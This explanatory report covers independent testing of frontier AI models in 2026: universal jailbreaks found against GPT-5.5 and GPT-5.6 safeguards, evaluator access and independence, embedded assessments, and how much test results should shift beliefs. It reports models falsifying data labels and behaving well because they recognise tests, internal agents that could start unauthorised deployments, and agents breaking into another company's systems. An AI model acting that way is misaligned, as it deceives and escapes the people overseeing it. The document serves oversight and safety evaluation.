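AISI attributes the differences between companies mostly to how much each spends on building and testing its defences, and to which of its models get the best defences. Differences between subjects can be just as large. Testers often broke the same model's protections much faster on other subjects than on biological misuse, partly because some monitors cover only one subject. Subjects with few harmless uses are also easier to defend. A company can block detailed questions about dangerous viruses without upsetting many customers, but blocking questions about software flaws would also hinder security staff, who need to find those flaws just as criminals do.

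More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition measured how often attacks succeeded rather than how many hours experts needed, so it is separate evidence for AISI's view that protection depends mainly on the company's effort. A more capable model may even be easier to attack if the software monitoring it has not kept up. Evaluators can't infer how well a new model is protected from its ability or from the previous model's results, so they have to test each one.

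### Models that anyone can download

Most of these layers don't work on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Users can remove its trained refusals cheaply with basic techniques and can choose not to run the monitors. The developer has no account to ban, and if someone discovers a new jailbreak, it can't fix the copies that people already have. Companies that let customers train a closed model further, or use it without some of its filters, may create similar weaknesses on a smaller scale.

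One possible defence is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. AISI described early evidence that removing certain harmful material from the training data can prevent a model from learning a harmful ability while leaving useful ones intact. But it was unclear how precisely this works in practice. It would probably be harder for hacking than for biology, because attacking software requires knowledge very similar to that needed to write and repair it.

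Protections on the best closed models therefore mostly give defenders time to prepare. AISI calls the period between the discovery of a capability and its wide availability to attackers an "adaptation buffer". If downloadable models stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, even perfect protections on every closed model would keep a new hacking ability from the public for only about that long. That may be enough time to fix many software flaws, but it is little time to prepare a country's hospitals or laboratories for a new biological threat.

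### Results from 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its "strongest set of safeguards to date". AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests. According to OpenAI's playbook for evaluators, the jailbreak worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, including when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

AISI then tested GPT-5.6 over several rounds, and OpenAI improved the protections in response to each jailbreak AISI reported. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before releasing the model in July, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, and could see immediately how the classifiers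 had labelled a message. A real attacker would lack this access and might need much longer to find a jailbreak.

OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 help explain why fixing one jailbreak doesn't make a model secure. The company used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With blocking on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further fixes it succeeded on none. That last result applies only to that jailbreak, and AISI's results suggest that a skilled team would find another.

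FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures the strength of protections in dollars instead of hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models, tested under identical conditions. The protections on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while the testers did not break those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports AISI's earlier finding that some companies protect their models far better than others.

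GPT-5.6 Sol withstood one outside test in the same month that OpenAI reported AISI's repeated success against it. Both results can be right, because AISI had inside information and OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported by the time FAR.AI published its results. But a user who saw only the leaderboard would have too much confidence in the model, because a better-equipped attacker might succeed where one team with one budget failed.

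Claude Fable 5 may be the first exception to AISI's record of breaking every system. AIxploria's *The US Government Just Pulled the Plug on Claude Fable 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the US government, AISI and private testers took part in thousands of hours of testing before the model's June launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account of other people's testing, so it is weaker evidence than a report from AISI would be.

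Soon afterwards, a reported jailbreak led to a US government directive, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could already do what the jailbreak unlocked. If that is correct, the episode does not contradict the testers' result. They were looking for an attack that worked across many requests, and finding none did not rule out a narrower one.

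The most favourable results for OpenAI concern GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private firms looked for jailbreaks that would get past the company's rules without making the model less capable, and found none that qualified. However, OpenAI's own searches, which used inside information, found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploiting software flaws. The company says it took steps against them. The card's section on safeguards also lists no test by AISI, which had broken the protections on both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. The firms' failure is encouraging, but it is not directly comparable with AISI's earlier results.

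OpenAI also measured how well Astra resists jailbreaks without monitors. Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in the most serious biology category, compared with 10.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had designed the attacks to beat earlier models, so the comparison exaggerates the improvement. Sol's low score still shows that a model's safety can depend heavily on the monitors around it.

Stronger protections also block more legitimate work. SecureBio tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of biology requests with their safeguards on. Astra answered 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 33.8% for Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These percentages don't account for differences in danger, and some of the requests that were wrongly answered may be much more dangerous than others. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff with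 Fable 5, deliberately blocking some harmless security requests to be surer of catching dangerous ones.

### What expert hours leave out

The seven hours in AISI's comparison is an expert's time, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. But a novice may be able to copy a published attack instead. The 10-minute jailbreak was already public, and a seven-hour one could be copied too once somebody published it. Novices may not need a jailbreak at all. AISI found that models answered some malicious requests directly, and participants in the uplift trial by Zhang and colleagues reported that safeguards rarely stopped them.

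Automation can also replace some of the expert's time. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Where such a technique works, the cost of an attack depends partly on computing power, so it is useful to measure attacks in dollars, as FAR.AI does, as well as in hours.

Neither measure captures how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that scores four things: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can get hold of it. Expert hours are relevant mainly to the last. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is the software flaw Log4Shell. A jailbreak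 that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would add nothing now that every scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic has an interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its own models, but its distinction between jailbreaks that add to existing tools and those that don't is sound.

AISI cautions that how often a model complies with requests doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. Active Site's novices used models without the usual biology filters and still got bad advice, as an attacker with a perfect jailbreak would have. That bad advice is less reassuring about newer models, which make fewer mistakes, and about hacking, where an agent can test its own work.

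The time it takes to find a jailbreak doesn't show how likely an attacker is to get caught. An attacker may lose several accounts while looking for one, or lose access halfway through using it. OpenAI says its automated and manual reviews can lead to a ban, but not how often or how quickly they catch attackers. Quick detection matters more for short attacks. Someone who needs weeks of advice on laboratory work gives the company many chances to notice, but GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through AISI's hardened network took just over five hours, so a review the next morning would be too late to stop a similar attack.

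## Who controls the tests and who acts on the results

AISI broke GPT-5.6's protections quickly partly because OpenAI let it read the monitor's reasoning and the company's exact rules, which OpenAI could have refused to do. Before a closed model is released, its developer usually decides who tests it, what the testers can see, how long they have and how much they can publish. Critics therefore say that the companies control outside evaluation.

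Anyone can test a downloadable model without permission, and government institutes bring their own tasks and staff. OpenAI says that outside teams apply their own methods in its independent testing. But a company that doesn't write the test can still set the conditions, which can determine how useful the result is.

### How much an evaluator can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

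With *black-box* access, evaluators can send the model prompts and read its responses. The company may also show them the model's written reasoning, switch off the filters around the model, or provide a version that was not trained to refuse. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets evaluators train it further on data they choose. With *white-box* access, evaluators can see and change the model's internal activity as it runs, and they have more control over the further training.

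Deeper access makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model chooses between two actions and picks the harmful one once in 1,000 runs. An evaluator who runs the test 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the harmful choice (0.999¹⁰⁰). Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. With those, the evaluator could see the one-in-1,000 chance in a single run. This works best for short answers, because an agent that takes hundreds of steps can go wrong in too many ways for the evaluator to add up all their probabilities.

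Extra training can bring out abilities that prompts alone don't, so it gives a better idea of the most a model can do. White-box access might also help evaluators detect evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in a model's output, because researchers have tools to search a model's internals for representations of concepts such as lying and honesty.

Evaluators also need information that only the company has. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but METR could not check this without the full internal reports. Those reports could also have helped it see whether a low score in the company's tests came from a weak model or from weak testing.

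Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as a list of the model's protections | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods and margins of error of internal tests | A significant jump in ability |
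| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and transcripts | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. It calls for evaluators to get "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but it doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues match the three phrases, in that order, to their three levels of access. On their reading, a company could give outsiders black-box access and minimal information and still follow best practice. They add that these standards may change.

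The code is more specific about time, giving at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or rerun tests that failed. Short access can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if nobody has time to check an alarming result.

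A short deadline limited what Apollo Research could conclude from its test of GPT-6 Astra. According to Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, it had a near-final version for three days and could see the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also mentioned being in a test in 41–51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. With more time, it could have tried to find out whether the model had become more honest or was behaving well only because it recognised the tests. Seven months earlier, Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

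Companies have reasons to limit access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works for several companies might carry one company's secrets to another. Long tests also take staff time and can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluator may test a version quite different from the public one. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems, for example by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. They add that other industries already protect sensitive information during inspections.

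### Money and outside ties

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts free model access and computing credits from the companies. Refusing payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, in which a company pays for a report and wants it to be favorable. METR still depends on the companies, though, because it couldn't do most of this work without access to unreleased models.

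*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 of the system cards that companies publish with their models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 others, or roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in different companies' cards, and some receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides the funding, which is more concentrated than chance alone would produce.

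These figures cover only the tests that companies choose to cite in their own system cards, so they don't measure how much outside testing takes place. METR's report on a downloadable Chinese model, for example, might not appear in any card. The funding data also cover only what evaluators and funders disclose. Still, many readers look to system cards for evidence that a new model is safe, and about two-thirds of the tests cited there are the developer's own.

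The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets out conditions for an evaluator's independence. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The last condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because even a flat fee gives an evaluator a reason to please the company if it hopes to be hired again, and free access has the same effect.

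Critics also argue that people who took up this work because they fear AI will look hardest for frightening results, and that funders who share the fear will reward them for finding some. Dramatic findings also bring publicity, as the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA did. Many people in the field have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which an AI catastrophe is a leading concern. The movement's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which has made grants to Apollo, SecureBio and RAND. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

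Defenders reply that most people who study a danger believe it is serious, and that researchers' motives don't make their results wrong. Evaluators have also published many results that a campaigner would have withheld. METR reported that GPT-4 could not replicate itself and that AI slowed experienced developers down, and Active Site published its null result.

These examples show that evaluators do publish unexciting results, but not how many went unpublished. The risk of bias also depends on the kind of test. In a hacking test, the model either finds the hidden string or doesn't, whatever the evaluator hopes. In a test for deception, the evaluator invents the scenario, decides how strongly to push the model and chooses which transcript to quote, so the evaluator's beliefs can affect the result much more. A result is more credible if someone with different funding gets a similar one. The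 most alarming hacking results come from AISI, a government body, although Open Philanthropy has funded some of the tests that government evaluators used.

An evaluator's dependence on companies may therefore give it a reason to soften a finding, while its funders' beliefs may give it a reason to overstate one. Readers can't assume that these pressures cancel out.

### Who decides what gets published

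A company that can't influence a finding may still be able to keep it from the public. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about it. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but the disclosure doesn't show whether OpenAI asked for any changes.

METR negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The report covers AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR first wrote each company a private report. After each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. It concluded that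 the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but not robust ones.

None of the four companies could veto the report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments. But METR disclosed that the companies had other ways to influence what the public learned.

Until a company approved the use of its non-public information in the report, it could withdraw for any reason, and METR would not disclose that the company had taken part. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. A company with more embarrassing evidence would have had more reason to withdraw, so the four that stayed may not be typical.

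Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It said that these changes had removed some interesting details supporting its main claims.

METR also held back because it needed good relations with the companies. It contested few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capability or safety. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Omitting claims one can't defend is good practice, but METR says its relationships with companies affected these judgments, so it may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones. A reader who commented on METR's summary concluded more harshly that the evaluator needs the relationship more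 than the company needs the evaluation.

METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about these compromises is a reason to trust it. The public report is probably a fair account of METR's view, though with less detail and criticism than METR could have included. A company with redaction rights can't make METR change its conclusion, but its redactions can prevent readers from checking that conclusion, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research.

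OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists this among the seven principles the company issued in September. The delay is sensible for a jailbreak, because publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding about how the company monitors its own agents, unless the details would help someone exploit any gap in that monitoring.

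### Working inside the company

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so a dangerous model could do harm before any outsider sees it. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which an evaluator can't learn by prompting a model. And a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing the final version could not have prevented incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which began earlier in development.

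The proposed remedy is to embed evaluators in AI companies. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that banks, nuclear plants and meat producers already have inspectors on site. METR tried the idea in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The exercise found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that a test of the model alone would have missed.

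In September, after details of the Hugging Face break-in became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having embedded evaluators. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

None of these promises defined employee-like access. Charnock and colleagues proposed giving evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The company would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would work at the company continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could redact sensitive information but not bad news. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators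 lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules on discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The table draws on the assessors' announcements and on OpenAI's description, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length.

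| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study of monitoring is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment |
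| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The Goodfire agreement looks the least like independent evaluation. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks it resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessment written mainly for the company does little to help the public check the company's claims.

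The other assessors published some of their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

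Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar division of control. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce controls the text of its report and can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level oversight body, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

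The most important restriction on Transluce is that it can't publish any results about unreleased models. Its staff will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, and such models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators. If Transluce found that the model was dangerous, the oversight committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public in its report.

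In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope of the agreements. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed real conversations with employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. That could discourage an employee who wants to report a problem without management knowing.

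OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz reports that the company presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, a claim he finds plausible. But he notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further.

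The agreements do not meet that pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and having to notify management before talking to staff is a restriction few employees face. The agreements still give outsiders access they rarely had before, including to training records, intermediate versions of models and logs of suspicious behaviour. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

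How much the limits matter depends on the claim being tested. One claim Apollo will test is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear case in the logs would refute it, but finding none proves little unless Apollo can see most of the logs. If there were three such cases, scattered at random, and Apollo could see a tenth of the logs, it would miss all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). With access to nine-tenths of the logs, it would miss all three 0.1% of the time (0.1³).

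Apollo seems to share the concern. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the job as covering "one part of one model's training". If the scope stays the same, Apollo could still find a serious problem, but it could not rule out serious problems across OpenAI's models.

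METR had wider access at Anthropic this autumn, but the company still decided what the public could read. An embedded evaluator with excellent access can help the company and reassure its board, but if the report is heavily redacted, outsiders have to rely on the evaluator's judgment.

### What happens after a finding

Even a well-supported, fully published finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. The Belfer Center tried to measure how often people act on findings in its study of 449 reports and 1,120 findings.

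Casper, Singh and colleagues, who carried out the study, classified 211 of the findings (19%) as adverse. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and had to point to a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. The 19% share suggests that evaluators don't publish only alarming results, but this evidence is weak because the definition excludes alarming results about unnamed models, such as those in AISI's trends report.

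Of these adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company documented publicly and linked explicitly to the finding.

Companies did not necessarily ignore the other 154. A company may fix a security flaw quietly, because announcing the repair would tell attackers where to look. It may describe a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator who prompted it, or release a better-protected model that makes the finding obsolete. It may also have strengthened its protections as a precaution before the evaluator reported anything. In some cases, the company may have investigated the finding and had good reason to think it was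 wrong. Companies also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

So the 14% of findings with a documented response is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often companies act. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the other 154 findings, the true rate would be about 57%. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether it is nearer 14% or 57%, and the study concludes only that there is little public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way others can trace and verify.

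A public response does not guarantee that the problem is fixed. AISI kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 after OpenAI had responded to earlier ones. A problem should count as solved only after a second test confirms the fix, preferably one run by the people who found the problem.

Governments have rarely taken binding action in response to adverse findings. The researchers found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had some documented influence on policy, and only one of those 40 cases involved binding action. The true number with some influence may be higher, because findings can influence officials who never cite them. The researchers are less likely to have missed much binding action, because it leaves a clearer public record.

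The EU's code now calls for independent evaluators, and Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. But the Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has complied with a section of the law that is mainly about publishing a safety framework. A company could pass the audit without responding to an evaluator's warning about one of its models.

The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and checking the repairs. Charnock and colleagues propose a version that a company could adopt without waiting for a law. A named senior employee would be accountable for reviewing an embedded evaluator's recommendations, and the company would publish which ones it intended to adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. Serious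 unresolved problems would go to the board and, if that failed, to a government body. Readers could then tell which findings the company had fixed, disputed or ignored.

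## Whether the findings justify alarm

Companies have publicly answered few of the adverse findings about their models. How much this matters depends on how much danger the findings reveal, and people who know the same results disagree about how much that is. Some argue that rising scores justify precautions now. Others think scores are a poor guide to harm because an attacker still faces obstacles and defences. Still others think testing can make matters worse by giving false comfort or by leaving outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous.

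### The argument for precaution

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the science for governments, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It finds that models are improving quickly at tasks relevant to cyberattacks, biological weapons and autonomous operation, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge. It calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

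Bengio and colleagues think testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed. If the possible harm is severe and hard to undo, it makes sense to add protections before anyone has proved that a model is dangerous.

The review itself does not draw that conclusion, because it makes no policy recommendations. UK AISI comes closer with its idea of an "adaptation buffer" for defenders. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. But if the experts based their opinions on the same test results, the survey adds little to the evidence.

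The premise about rising scores is the weakest. Bengio and colleagues themselves describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

### The argument that scores are a poor guide to harm

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor build an argument on that gap. Their premise is that most steps in an attack are harmless in themselves. A model asked for a persuasive email can't detect whether the email will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. The danger comes from the attacker's plan, which the model may never be given. They conclude that the main defences belong later in an attack, in email filters, secure browsers and checks on orders for biological materials.

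Kapoor and Narayanan add that defenders can use the same abilities. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they point out that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a core part of defence. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that restricting models achieves much, because people can get similar abilities elsewhere within months. They would rather invest in *resilience*, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

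A review of 210 safety benchmarks, *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), supports doubts about scores. It found that 79% of the benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, as if that rate were a probability of harm, and leave out how severe the harm would be. Many of these benchmarks measure things like toxic language, so the figure isn't specific to dangerous-capability tests, but it is easy to misread a virology score in the same way.

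The argument is weaker for hacking than for biology, because a capable model leaves a hacker much less to do. Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this in the 2026 essay. They write that attackers don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the economy, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

Kapoor and Narayanan's original essay was more dismissive of misaligned AI. It called a catastrophe of that kind a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expected organisations to try AI systems in minor roles first, where a badly behaved one would fail and its owners would redesign it. The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits that account, because the agents failed during a test but also broke into another company's systems before anyone stopped them. In *The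 AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to that case and others, looking for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative, but expect people and institutions to limit how quickly it changes society. They want a broad set of defences against its harms, centred on resilience.

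### The argument that testing gives false comfort

Some campaigners who want governments to ban superintelligent AI object to the tests for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that a test prevents harm only if somebody must act on a bad result, which the law has seldom required. They also argue that when leading experts warn of human extinction, a developer should have to show that its work is safe before continuing. Under outside testing, the company instead continues by default, and outsiders have to show that a particular model is dangerous.

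Some evidence supports the complaint about consequences, since few of the serious findings in the Belfer Center's study drew a documented response. The complaint about the burden of proof is really about the law, because evaluators did not create companies' freedom to release models. A law that required proof of safety would also need people who could test that proof. However, a company can use an uneventful test as reassurance even when the evaluator never called the model safe.

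In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works with METR, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor who confirms a vague claim hasn't established much. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good benchmark score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on that benchmark.

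Cotra wants outside evaluators to produce new evidence about specific questions and to publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. That would let companies copy one another's safety methods, give outsiders a say in safety standards, and expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to a company. She concedes that METR's Hugging Face report was not fully open, because METR published its methods but not its prompts or code.

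### How much a result should change a belief

Suppose that, before seeing any tests, a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model gives novices serious uplift in making a biological weapon. The model then passes a test of virology knowledge. A model that gives such uplift would pass 95% of the time, but one that doesn't might still pass 70% of the time, because answering virology questions is not the same as getting a novice through months of laboratory work.

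In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models like this one, the danger is real in 100, and 95 of those pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 630 also pass. That makes 725 passing models, of which 95 are dangerous. A pass should therefore raise the reader's estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 13%.

A trial with human participants can change a reader's estimate of the risk much more. The table compares the possible results of a trial with an 80% chance of detecting serious uplift if it exists and a 5% chance of a false positive. All percentages are illustrative.

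| Result | Chance of this result if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model passes a knowledge test | 95% | 70% | 13% |
| Trial finds uplift (80% power) | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| Trial finds no uplift (80% power) | 20% | 95% | 2% |
| Trial finds no uplift (30% power) | 70% | 95% | 8% |

The general rule is

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if the danger is real / chance if it is not)

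A result is strong evidence when it is much more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, or much less likely, however impressive or disappointing it looks. The knowledge test result multiplies the odds that the danger is real by less than 1.4, while the positive trial result multiplies them by 16.

Active Site's null result is close to the last row. Its trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If a reader had put the chance of a doubling at 10%, with no effect as the only alternative, the null result should lower that estimate to about 7%. The same starting estimate for a tripling should fall to about 3%.

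Many rising scores make a weaker case than the same number of independent results would, because a model that knows a lot of biology will tend to pass all the knowledge tests whether or not it can help a novice. Under the same rule, passing ten tests like the one in the table would raise the belief from 10% to about 70% if the results were independent, but only to 13% if the tests all measured exactly the same thing. The true value lies between those extremes, and a different kind of test usually adds more than another question set. Anthropic, which has its own models to assess, also says that judging biological risk takes more than a quiz, and calls for tests with real people that resemble the feared scenario.

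People can also read the same trial correctly and still disagree because they started with different estimates. After the positive trial in the table, someone who started at 1% would reach 14%, and someone who started at 50% would reach 94%. No test provides the starting estimate. In an essay listed in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their objection also applies to the 10% used here. The calculation can show which results should change people's minds, but a government can't use it to work out how likely an attack is.

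### Misuse outside the tests

Most of the detailed public evidence of misuse comes from AI companies, which can see how people use their products but also choose which cases to publish. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out an espionage campaign, not just to get advice. They targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

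The company had detected the campaign in mid-September, about seven months before AISI reported that a model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. In this case, a model that couldn't complete a long attack alone in a test was already useful to people who could choose its targets.

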